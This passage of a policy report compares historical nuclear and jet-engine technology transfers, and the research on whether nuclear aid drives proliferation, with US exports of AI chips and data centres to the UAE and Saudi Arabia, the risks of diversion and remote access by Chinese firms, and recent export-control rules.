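In 1971 Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned his Indian counterpart, Indira Gandhi, that Canada would have to reconsider its cooperation if India set off an explosion with Canadian help. India did so on 18 May 1974, 18 years after the reactor agreement, using plutonium from CIRUS. It described the test as a peaceful explosion that might help with mining or moving earth. As Andersen notes, few people accepted this, because the technology for a peaceful nuclear explosion and for a bomb is essentially the same. The promise had never defined "peaceful", so India could claim to have kept it.

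Canada then suspended nuclear cooperation, but this had little effect on what India could already do. India ran CIRUS, the reactor that had made the plutonium, until 2010. Canada had also been helping India build power reactors in Rajasthan, and Indian engineers later built more than a dozen others based on the same design.

The harm to Canada and the United States lay in the example India set and in Pakistan's determination to match it. India did not become an enemy of either supplier, though it signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1971 and its relations with Washington were poor for years. In 2008, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states formed in response to India's 1974 test, exempted India from its usual rules. India has since signed cooperation agreements with both of its original suppliers and with other countries. According to remarks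 published by the Arms Control Association, if India can run its civilian reactors on imported uranium, it can put more of its own uranium into weapons. It could do so while obeying every condition on the imported fuel.

### Iran and what stayed after 1979

The reactor that the United States gave Iran started up in Tehran in 1967, ten years after the two countries began to cooperate. The five-megawatt reactor ran on uranium enriched to 93 per cent. Iran promised peaceful use and accepted IAEA inspection. In 1970 it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. From 1975 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained several dozen Iranian nuclear engineers in a special master's course.

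The United States was more careful about enrichment and reprocessing technology. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller lists Iran among five countries to which it opposed exports of this technology in the 1970s. In each case, it either stopped the export or secured tighter safeguards.

The revolution ended the alliance in 1979, 22 years after the first agreement. Iran kept the reactor, its fuel, the hot cells and the engineers who stayed or came home. It also had a half-built West German power station at Bushehr. In 1988, 21 years after the Tehran reactor started up, Iran began using it for covert plutonium experiments. Iranian scientists learned some chemistry from them, but a reactor of this size makes plutonium too slowly to support an arsenal.

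The reactor later mattered more because it needed fuel. After the United States stopped supplying it, Argentina converted the reactor to run on uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent and delivered a load in 1993. As that load ran low, talks about a replacement failed, and in February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20 per cent itself, citing the needs of the Tehran reactor. Enriching uranium to that level takes most of the work needed to reach weapon grade, so the reactor that the United States had given Iran in the 1960s provided a civilian reason for a large step towards a bomb.

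Other suppliers provided the means of taking that step. Kroenig identifies China and Pakistan as the sources of Iran's enrichment and reprocessing help, beginning between 1984 and 1995. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* lists six Iranian facilities that an attacker would probably have to destroy to set the programme back significantly: the enrichment plants at Natanz and near Qom, the heavy-water plant at Arak, the uranium conversion centre at Isfahan, the Bushehr power station and the Tehran reactor. The United States had supplied only the Tehran reactor. In June 2025 it bombed Natanz, Isfahan and the plant near Qom.

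American aid to Iran is a weaker precedent than the Soviet case because the United States withheld the most dangerous technology. Iran changed sides just as completely, but it kept little from the United States that could lead directly to a weapon. It eventually got the withheld technology from other states.

Conventional weapons gave Iran a more immediate benefit. Days after Iraq invaded in September 1980, Iran used F-4 Phantoms that the Shah had bought from the United States to attack Iraq's French-built Osiraq reactor. Iran kept some of its Phantoms flying for decades without American support by taking parts from other aircraft and buying or making replacements.

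### Pakistan and onward transfer

China's nuclear help to Pakistan caused harm even though Pakistan never turned against China. Kroenig dates the main help to 1981 to 1986. *Overcoming Pakistan's Nuclear Dangers* (2014) puts the weapon-grade uranium that China supplied at 50 kilograms, about enough for two bombs by the IAEA's cautious measure. Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully operational, so Pakistan received the tacit knowledge that China had lacked when the Soviet specialists left Lanzhou.

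No known agreement prevented Pakistan from passing any of this on. China did not join the NPT until 1992, and it wanted a stronger Pakistan because both countries had fought India. The aid achieved that goal. Kroenig thinks Pakistan assembled its first weapon in 1990. Pakistan tested several in 1998 and remains one of China's closest partners.

A. Q. Khan's network was already exporting by then, and sensitive technology went from Pakistan to Iran, Libya and North Korea between 1987 and 2002. China is not responsible for all of it, since Khan had taken the basic centrifuge designs from Urenco's Dutch operations in the 1970s. The weapon design is a clearer example of Chinese technology spreading further than China intended. When Libya gave up its nuclear programme at the end of 2003, it handed over drawings of a Chinese warhead from the 1960s, some with notes in Chinese. China had shared the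 design with Pakistan, a trusted partner, about twenty years earlier.

Some of the harm fell on China itself. North Korea, which borders China, already had a reactor that produced plutonium, and Pakistani centrifuge technology helped it towards a second source of bomb material. *Overcoming Pakistan's Nuclear Dangers* nevertheless judges China's own record of nuclear exports to be worse than Pakistan's. It also rejects the idea that India was to blame for what Pakistan sold.

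At a discussion reported by the Carnegie Endowment, the physicist David Albright, who has studied Khan's network closely, thought that networks as extensive would be rare because they are so hard to organise. Khan's suppliers had to make, hide and ship large numbers of precision parts through several countries. His reasoning would not apply to a technology that fits in a computer file.

### British jet engines, 1946

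The quickest harm came from a commercial sale. In 1946 the British government allowed Rolls-Royce to sell jet engines to the Soviet Union, Britain's ally until the previous year. The Soviets received about 55 Nene and Derwent engines in all. Britain badly needed export income and hoped for better trade with Moscow. According to most accounts, the Soviets also promised not to put the engines to military use.

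The Soviet Union already had jet engines based on captured German designs, but the Nene produced more than twice their thrust. Soviet designers had plans for a fast, swept-wing fighter but no engine powerful enough for it. The prototype of the MiG-15 flew in December 1947 with an imported Nene, while Soviet engineers took others apart, measured them and put a copy into production as the RD-45. The hardest part to copy was the alloy for the turbine blades, which had to withstand great heat. According to a popular story, a Soviet visitor to the Rolls-Royce factory collected metal shavings on the soles of his shoes. Whether or not this happened, Soviet metallurgists had to develop a suitable alloy, because they could not learn how to make one from the finished engine.

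MiG-15s entered the Korean War in November 1950, four years after the sale, and fought the air forces of the United States and its allies. They made daylight raids so dangerous that American B-29 bombers switched to flying at night. Rolls-Royce had also licensed the Nene to an American manufacturer, so when a US Navy Panther shot down a MiG-15 on 9 November 1950, both aircraft had engines descended from the same British design.

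Relations were already worsening when Britain made the sale. Winston Churchill, by then out of office, had given his "iron curtain" speech in March 1946. Britain also could not have kept the advantage for long, because Soviet engineers were working on their own powerful engines. The sale probably saved them a few years, and the Korean War took place during those years.

The Soviet Union could exploit a few dozen sample engines because it had a large aircraft industry. Few other countries in 1946 could have copied a Nene even with the drawings. The capability a recipient retains depends on what it can already make as well as on what the technology can do, so an assessment of the technology alone is incomplete.

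### Counting weapons programmes

Scholars have tried to measure the effect of nuclear aid across all countries. Their results differ partly because they counted different kinds of aid.

Fuhrmann used the broadest measure. His more than 2,000 agreements cover any civilian transfer of nuclear technology, materials or know-how between two states, from training courses to power stations. He argues that such aid makes a weapons programme cheaper to begin, so leaders who face a new threat are more tempted to begin one. India fits this argument well because the reactor came in 1956, before the war with China and the Chinese nuclear test. He used India and Pakistan as case studies and concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

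Kroenig measured only sensitive nuclear assistance, a much narrower category. His data cover 1945 to 2000. Three of the 12 countries that received sensitive help (China, Israel and Pakistan) went on to acquire nuclear weapons, or 25 per cent. Six of the roughly 144 other countries in his analysis acquired them, or about 4 per cent.

The recipients differed from other countries in many ways, so Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the chance that a state without nuclear weapons will acquire them in a given year. He controlled for wealth, industry, rivalries, nuclear-armed allies, type of government and openness to trade, and found that sensitive help raised this chance by 711 per cent, to about eight times its level without that help. When he instead matched recipients of sensitive help with similar states that had received none, the increase was more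 than 1,200 per cent.

These percentages are less exact than they look. The standard error Kroenig reports for the eightfold estimate implies a 95 per cent range from about twice the risk to about 28 times, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure but its size is uncertain. Industrial capacity had a much larger estimated effect, at about 30 times the risk. This is consistent with the jet engine case, where the copy depended on factories the Soviet Union already had.

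The IAEA, an international body, inspects its members and also runs technical assistance projects for them. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that states receiving its help with the fuel cycle, meaning the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, were more likely to proliferate. Aid can evidently be associated with proliferation even when no government is using it to win over an ally.

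Miller used a different measure and got a different result. He looked at whether a country had a power reactor, operating or under construction, and whether it began a weapons programme the following year. From 1954 to 2000, countries with an operating power reactor began weapons programmes in 0.17 per cent of the years observed, compared with 0.25 per cent for countries without one. When he also counted reactors under construction, countries with reactors had the higher rate, at 0.51 per cent against 0.20 per cent. But countries that build reactors tend to be richer and more industrialised. After he controlled for this, the remaining difference was small and not statistically significant.

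His list of individual countries is easier to interpret. Twenty-eight countries had nuclear energy programmes and never pursued a weapon. Of the 17 that pursued one after 1954, only five had begun an energy programme first, and only Argentina already had a power reactor running. Historians doubt that Argentina wanted a bomb at all.

### Did the aid cause the weapons?

A state that wants the bomb has good reason to seek nuclear help, including help that looks civilian. If the ambition usually comes first and leads to the aid, refusing the aid might change little. In China, for example, Mao wanted a weapon before the first Soviet agreement. Miller found that France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan began their weapons programmes before they started building power reactors.

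Kroenig's best attempt to separate the effect of nuclear help from the desire for a bomb is a test limited to the 18 states already trying to build one. Those that received sensitive help were still about four times as likely to acquire a weapon in a given year. Egypt's case supports his argument. It asked both the Soviet Union and China for such help, was refused, and never built a weapon. Desire could still explain part of the test's result, because the states that wanted a bomb most may also have tried hardest to find a supplier.

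For civilian aid, suppliers' motives provide part of an answer. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, found that states give nuclear help to strengthen allies, to win over the enemies of their enemies, and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies. Agreements therefore reflect what suppliers want as well as what recipients want. But a state that shares a dangerous enemy with its supplier could seek both an ally and a bomb for that reason. None of these studies can directly measure how much a government wanted nuclear weapons before the aid arrived.

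The small number of nuclear states is a harder problem. Kroenig's estimate depends on China, Israel and Pakistan, the three recipients that acquired the bomb. He still found the effect after removing each in turn, but only two such recipients remained each time. Miller's figures are just as fragile. His rate of 0.17 per cent reflects a single case, Argentina, in 592 country-years with an operating power reactor, so one more weapons programme would have doubled it. Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited power to detect an effect, but argues that a large danger hidden by sparse data should have produced large positive estimates, whereas most of his are small and negative.

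With so few cases, how a scholar codes each one also matters. Kroenig records China as having received help with reprocessing plutonium, although in August 1960 China had not yet decided on a reprocessing plant. He lists Egypt as a recipient because of French help in 1980, but elsewhere treats it as a country that failed because it lacked a supplier. A yes-or-no entry cannot distinguish a working plant from a contract that never produced one. Fuhrmann's data on agreements have a similar weakness. Miller points out that more than twenty countries signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a reactor.

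Other specialists soon criticized Fuhrmann's article in the journal that had published it (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues 2010, *Correspondence*). Fuhrmann later separated his agreements by type, and *Atomic Assistance* (Fuhrmann 2012) found that even agreements about nuclear power were associated with more attempts to build weapons.

Miller and Fuhrmann can both be right, since Miller's data leave out research reactors such as CIRUS and the one in Tehran. Miller suggests that power stations attract attention that smaller projects escape. In 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries seeking the bomb, analysts underestimated the weapons programme 51.5 per cent of the time if the country had no power reactor built or under way, and 14.8 per cent of the time if it had one. In any given year, the United States was also more than three times as likely to impose sanctions on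 a country with an energy programme as on one without. A supplier that has provided only a research reactor and trained a few dozen physicists has less to monitor and less leverage over the recipient.

A supplier can use nuclear help to discourage a recipient from building a bomb, as the United States did with Sweden. The Swedish government began nuclear energy work in the 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb. By the early 1960s its reactors depended on American heavy water, which it had agreed to use peacefully. Swedish officials then concluded that reactors running on enriched uranium would be cheaper. The United States supplied that uranium, kept its price low to encourage this choice, and required inspections. Sweden could no longer build a bomb without wrecking its plans for electricity, and it gave up the idea. Washington later used its control of nuclear supplies to put similar pressure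 on Taiwan and South Korea.

This restraint lasts only as long as the recipient values the trade. Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea were all friendly to the United States, and Miller himself says that such countries are easy cases for his argument. Iran had no American nuclear trade left to lose after 1979. His finding is reassuring about recipients that remain partners, but much less so about those that have already broken away.

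### Weapons and rivalry are separate outcomes

All of these studies measure whether the recipient sought or acquired nuclear weapons, not whether it became the supplier's rival. An assessor worried about a partner changing sides needs to know the second at least as much as the first, and treating the first as a substitute can mislead. For example, Israel counts as a proliferation failure although it never threatened France. American aid to Iran barely appears in Kroenig's data, although Iran has been an adversary of the United States for more than four decades.

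The table sorts Kroenig's 12 recipients by both outcomes, with their suppliers in brackets. It adds India, American aid to Iran, and West Germany, which also received sensitive technology from the United States. "Rival" means the supplier and recipient later fought each other or came to treat each other as military adversaries.

| | Became the supplier's rival | Did not become the supplier's rival |
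|---|---|---|
| **Acquired nuclear weapons** | China (Soviet Union) | Israel (France); Pakistan (China, France); North Korea (Pakistan); India (Canada, United States) |
| **Did not acquire them** | Iran (United States); Iraq (Italy) | Japan, Taiwan and Egypt (France); Brazil (West Germany); Algeria (China); Libya (Pakistan); Iran (China, Pakistan); West Germany (United States) |

China, the case most people have in mind when they warn against arming a future enemy, is the only recipient here that both acquired the bomb and became its supplier's rival (top left). Of Kroenig's 12 recipients, four eventually acquired nuclear weapons, counting North Korea, which tested one in 2006, and two became a supplier's rival.

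Some of these entries are debatable. Iraq is included because Italian aircraft took part in the 1991 Gulf War, 15 years after Italy began helping Iraq with reprocessing. France, which had built Osiraq, fought in the same war. Neither country had an enduring rivalry with Iraq, so if the definition required one, only China would qualify among the 12. France and Israel fell out in 1967, when France stopped selling Israel arms, but they did not become adversaries.

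Several suppliers and their allies tolerated a partner's nuclear ambitions because the partnership mattered more to them. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* describes how the United States tacitly accepted Israel's undeclared arsenal to keep a key regional partner. The United States also agreed to share sensitive technology with West Germany to avoid alienating an ally on the front line of the Cold War. Whether a recipient becomes a rival depends partly on the supplier, which can dislike what the recipient has done and still decide not to treat it as an enemy.

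Two of the 12 recipients became rivals of their suppliers, but that share is a poor estimate of the chance that the next recipient will change sides. The sample is small, some of the other relationships could still collapse, and suppliers chose these partners because they expected them to be reliable. A government that shares with states it trusts less should expect a higher share to become rivals. Partnerships built on a common enemy deserve particular caution. The Soviet Union and China first became partners against the United States, and the United States and the Shah's Iran against the Soviet Union.

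Nuclear trade may also bring the two countries closer. In a thesis on 14 partnerships between nuclear exporters and their customers, Podhorska found that exports of nuclear energy technology were followed by significantly larger arms transfers to the same countries. Joint financing of power stations had no clear effect on arms transfers. The nuclear exports may not be the cause, since governments that are already growing closer may trade more of both. Large arms sales are also not a reliable sign that a partnership will last. Iran was one of the biggest buyers of American weapons in the years just before its revolution.

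## Sharing AI chips and data centres

After 1979 Iran could still fly the Phantom fighter jets it had bought from the United States, although it had to strip some of them to repair others. A state that broke with its supplier of AI chips would also be left with working machines that slowly wore out and fell behind newer ones. This decline would protect the supplier less if the state already had many chips, if they stayed useful for a long time, or if it could buy more elsewhere.

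### What stays in the country

The chips, the building, and its power and cooling equipment are all on the recipient's territory. Nvidia has said that its chips contain no kill switch, so neither the company nor the US government could simply turn them off if relations with the recipient broke down.

American ownership of the site gives limited protection. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) mentions the risk that a host country could seize US companies' data centres. Russia did something similar with civil aircraft in 2022, when it kept about 400 that foreign leasing companies had to recall because of sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine.

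The computing power left behind could be large. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42, the leading Emirati AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Counted as single processors, these can each perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. If training uses 40 per cent of that peak speed, 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) would yield:

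35,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. A recipient that kept these chips could perform more than ten times that many operations every three months. To train a model with them, it would also need data and engineers.

A data centre's buildings and power supply would outlast its chips by decades, and they work with any manufacturer's chips after some refitting. Grid connections and cooling plants often take years to build, so a recipient that already has them could start using another supplier's chips sooner than one with an empty site.

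Who runs the site matters as much as it did at Lanzhou. Running a large cluster takes tacit knowledge, such as how to find the one failing part that is slowing down thousands of chips. American engineers would take most of this skill home with them, but local operators would keep it. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes G42 as short of talent and capacity compared with the big American cloud companies. That shortage limits what the UAE could do alone today, but it would shrink with each year that the UAE operated its own data centres.

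Installed software would also keep working after a break, at least until something else in the system changed. The programs that control the chips, including Nvidia's CUDA platform, run on the recipient's machines, and much of the software for building models is free to download.

### What the recipient would lose

Spare parts would be the first worry. Meta reported in 2024 that training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Faulty chips caused 148 of the interruptions, and faults in the chips' memory caused another 72. At that rate, there would be about 1,500 such faults a year, equal to 9 per cent of the number of chips.

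Many faulty chips work again after a restart or repair, so 9 per cent a year is probably too high an estimate of permanent losses. Even if every such fault destroyed a chip, about three quarters of the chips would still be running after three years (0.91³ ≈ 0.75). Older chips may fail more often, and a site also needs replacement network switches, pumps and power supplies. But the operator could repair some servers with parts from others, as Iran did with its aircraft, so a lack of spares would shrink the cluster without shutting it down.

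Losing updates and vendor support would affect the recipient more gradually. Security flaws would go unpatched, new software would increasingly require versions of Nvidia's programs that the recipient could not get, and its engineers would have to fix difficult faults without the manufacturer's help.

The recipient's largest loss would be new chips. According to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, only the United States can provide high-end chips at scale, because controls on chipmaking tools limit the quality and number of chips that Chinese firms can make. CFR's *Trump's AI Gamble* says that the United States has a monopoly, mainly in design, on advanced chips but not on the other main ingredients of advanced AI, which include data, algorithms and data centres. American leverage over a chip recipient therefore depends mostly on what the recipient still wants to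 buy.

### How quickly chips fall behind

Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, performs about one quadrillion (10¹⁵) 16-bit operations a second and reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes a second. Memory speed matters because a chip often has to wait for data. The B200, which followed about two years later, reaches roughly 2.25 quadrillion operations and 8 terabytes a second. Nvidia gives a memory speed of 22 terabytes a second for Rubin, its 2026 generation. On these figures, performance doubles about every eighteen months to two years.

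If performance doubles every *d* years, a chip that is *t* years older than the newest generation does 2^(−t/d) times as much work as a new one. With a doubling time of two years, 35,000 chips would match 17,500 new ones after two years and 8,750 after four. The Carnegie Endowment essay proposed a limit on licence-free sales that would double every year for three years to keep up with better chips. If performance doubled that fast, the same 35,000 chips would match fewer than 4,400 new ones after three years.

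This decline is only relative. A four-year-old chip still does everything it did when it was new, and better algorithms may let it do more. A recipient that wanted to run existing models for surveillance or military planning might not need the latest hardware.

A large number of weak chips can also replace a smaller number of strong ones. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* calls this workaround "radically inefficient" but effective, and argues that the United States underestimated it when designing the 2022 controls. The inefficiency mainly means spending more on hardware and electricity. Gulf states have money and cheap energy, so ageing chips would handicap them less than they would most other recipients.

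Ageing chips would matter most to a recipient trying to compete with the leading AI companies, which keep buying new chips in growing numbers. A Gulf state cut off from new chips today would probably be well behind those companies within two or three years, but it could remain a formidable regional power in AI for much longer.

### Why a chip is harder to copy than a jet engine

When Soviet engineers copied the Rolls-Royce engine, the turbine alloy was the main thing they could not learn from the finished engine. With an AI chip, almost every part involves something that engineers cannot learn by studying the finished chip.

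Nvidia's B200 chip contains 208 billion transistors. Engineers can photograph a chip layer by layer with an electron microscope and work out some of its circuits, but the photographs do not show how to make those layers with few enough defects for the chip to work. That knowledge is spread among the staff of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, and of the companies that supply its machines and materials. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

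China has come closest to building such an industry under American restrictions. According to CSIS, Huawei released a phone in September 2023 with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese company SMIC, although the controls had aimed to hold China at 14 or 16 nanometres. (Smaller numbers mean more advanced chips.) SMIC drew on years of experience and imported machines, as well as any designs it could study.

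The UAE and Saudi Arabia have no comparable factories, so owning American chips would not bring them closer to making their own. Chips that leaked from the Gulf to China would help Chinese companies mostly by giving them more computing power. Chinese engineers would learn little from these chips that they can't already learn from the many Nvidia chips they have.

### The United Arab Emirates, from suspicion to favoured status

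Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42. American officials worried for years about the company's links with Chinese technology firms, since equipment or staff from those firms could give Beijing access to American technology. G42 publicly renounced these links in December 2023. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024.

CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* reports that the Biden administration supported the Microsoft partnership while tightening its rules on chips. According to CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*, the administration required G42 to cut ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers. Negotiations took months, and the two governments did not reach a broader agreement before Biden left office.

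In January 2025, days before that departure, the administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia remained barred, and everyone else, including the Gulf states, fell in between.

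A middle-group country could import chips equal to 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if it signed an agreement with Washington. Trusted American cloud companies could exceed the cap but could put no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country. The rule also restricted exports of some model weights. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

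President Trump visited the Gulf the same month he abandoned the Diffusion Rule. In Abu Dhabi, he and the Emirati president announced a campus of AI data centres that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. Press reports described a preliminary plan to let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies. That would be ten times as many chips in one year as the rule's basic cap allowed over three, and most would be much faster than the H100. But Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* noted that the administration had yet to disclose, or perhaps even settle, important terms.

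In November 2025, six months after the deal, the Commerce Department approved 35,000 chips for G42, subject to security and reporting requirements. Measured by 16-bit speed, they equal about 88,000 H100s, more than the Diffusion Rule's basic allowance for the whole country. At that stage the United States still controlled the quantity, because G42 needed another licence to buy more.

On 10 July 2026, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the UAE to Country Group A:5, a favoured export category that otherwise consists largely of close American allies. The rule still requires licences for AI chips going to most companies in the UAE, but it exempts G42 and its subsidiary Core42, as well as eight American companies and their subsidiaries.

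The rule also exempts Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces. This has received less attention than the exemption for G42, but it may matter more after a break. G42 and Core42 will lose their exemption on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives further notice, and BIS expects them to become American companies by then or apply to keep it. The exemption for government agencies has no end date, though it doesn't cover state-owned companies or government contractors.

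#### The reasons and the objections

Besides Emirati investment and the partnership against Iran, the administration cites the UAE's role as a trading hub. The rule also calls the UAE a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods and notes that a BIS export control officer there works with the Emirati authorities.

That claim needs independent support, because the UAE's busy ports also make it attractive to smugglers. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* cites a source who said organised smugglers had sent AI chips to China from countries including the UAE. It also notes that Huawei and Alibaba Cloud operate in the UAE.

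Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy object that Washington asked for very little. They find no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia. G42 can now buy millions of chips without the security conditions that applied to its earlier shipments. They also argue that the US government now has less legal authority and visibility in the Gulf, which could make models harder to protect from theft. They point out that people close to Trump have benefited from Emirati connections.

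They also offer a possible defence of the decision. American officials may hope that closer ties will give them more influence over a state that could align with either side. The change may also have little immediate effect, since the war with Iran discourages investment in the region and G42 may struggle to use all the chips it can now buy.

If G42 became a mostly American-owned company, as promised, US authorities would have more oversight of its management and records, which would address part of the criticism. However, the chips would still be in the UAE, and a hostile Emirati government could seize them regardless of who owned the company.

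The objection about bargaining is the most persuasive. The United States has kept some leverage because it can still reverse the rule and stop future sales. But the July decision removed the limit on how many chips G42 could accumulate before a reversal, and the UAE made no public promise in exchange that would make a reversal less likely.

#### Saudi Arabia

In November 2025 the Commerce Department gave Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, the same allowance as G42: up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent. The July 2026 rule did not cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain still needs licences. Leber and colleagues expect Saudi Arabia, other Gulf states and Israel to ask for terms like the UAE's.

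The Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, by Elizabeth Dent, describes Saudi Arabia's ambition to control every layer of AI technology while working with both American and Chinese companies. This makes the country a somewhat harder case than its smaller purchases suggest, because a recipient that trains its own operators and keeps a second supplier ready would lose less if ties with the first ended. But Saudi Arabia still depends on imported chips, so it is far from independent.

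### Diversion and remote access

A Chinese company can gain access to an American chip hosted in another country even if that country remains a loyal partner of the United States. Someone can move the chip to China, or the company can rent the chip's computing power over the internet.

Physical diversion usually involves lying about who will use the chips. A buyer in a permitted country orders servers, perhaps through a shell company, and ships them to a restricted one. The Diffusion Rule would have let each company in a middle-group country buy chips equal to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The Carnegie Endowment essay warned that a smuggler could set up several companies and claim the allowance for each.

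Smuggling also shifts to other countries when export controls change. The United States extended its chip controls to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly because it feared diversion to China, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. The same essay predicted in May 2025 that further controls might push smuggling towards India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America. Eighteen months later, the United States introduced new licence requirements for five countries, including Brazil.

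Renting chips is easier than acquiring them, and because the chips never leave the data centre, inspectors who count them will find nothing missing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls renting the "path of least resistance" for organisations that cannot import chips. American export controls historically covered shipments of goods, and a Chinese company that rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia did not ship anything.

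A supplier can cut off access to rented chips, unlike smuggled ones, but the customer keeps whatever it has already made with them. If a Chinese company trains a model in a Malaysian data centre, it can copy the finished weights to China before the contract ends.

The investigation of Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, involves both routes. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports suspicions that the company diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China in violation of US controls. Megaspeed also provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the suspected sale of remote access to Chinese companies. Smuggling the chips would have broken existing rules, but it was much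 less clear whether renting them out was legal.

### Closing the remote-access gap

The House first passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but the bill stalled in the Senate. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) describes the revised version that the House passed in January 2026, which would bring remote use of controlled technology under export law. The Carnegie Endowment reported resistance from industry and from foreign governments wary of such broad American authority over an international service.

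The law firm Crowell explains that companies had been unsure which controls survived when the administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. A Chinese company therefore could not buy chips for its subsidiary in Singapore unless the exporter had a licence, but it could still rent them from a Singaporean owner.

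BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts that kind of rental by controlling the chips that go to the data centre. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. Exporters and data centres must check who their customers are and who owns them. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt.

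Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Customers who ran that many chips for a year at 40 per cent of peak speed could perform about 10²⁵ operations, half the estimate for training GPT-4.

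The threshold is therefore low enough to stop a Chinese company from openly training a leading model at one site. The rule counts data centres together if they share work over a network, which makes it harder to split a large contract between sites. A company could still rent small amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one very large model that way, but it could run many copies of an existing model.

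The rule also prevents an operator that bought chips for local customers from freely switching them to large Chinese contracts later. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator planning to expand, but much less so for one that has all the chips it needs. Chips age, however, so most operators will eventually want new ones, which helps the supplier.

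A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS can add other countries, and it has warned that governments tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or a lower export status. This gives friendly governments a reason to police companies on their territory.

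The November rule also addresses one of the complaints about the UAE. Leber and colleagues wrote in August that ending licences had removed the limits on Chinese remote access to Emirati data centres, since those limits were conditions of the licences. But the July rule left G42 subject to controls based on how a buyer uses the chips, and the new remote-access restriction is one of these. It should therefore apply to G42 for customers above the threshold.

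The Washington Institute essay still describes the Gulf as a major weak point. Chinese contractors, cloud customers or equipment could provide access to the chips without any being transferred, with or without the host company's knowledge. Dent wants independent checks of G42's operations, ownership and partners rather than diplomatic assurances. The new rule falls short of this because it relies on companies to investigate their own customers.

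### Selling chips to China itself

While the US government was trying to keep Chinese companies out of foreign data centres, it made it easier to sell them some chips directly. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would refuse licences for advanced chips going to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips.

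The H200 began shipping in 2024 and reads its memory at 4.8 terabytes a second. The policy allows chips below 6.5 terabytes a second, which excludes the B200. Exporters must show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. The buyer must screen for unauthorised remote users, and the exporter must list any remote users in China and several other countries.

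The policy covers exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still refuses by default when a Chinese company wants the same chips for a site abroad, so a company could receive H200s in Shanghai but would probably be refused them in Kuala Lumpur.

The policy appears to remain in force, since neither the November rule's summary nor Morrison Foerster's list of the changes mentions withdrawing it. Its future is less certain because, according to Tang, senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China.

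## Sharing model weights

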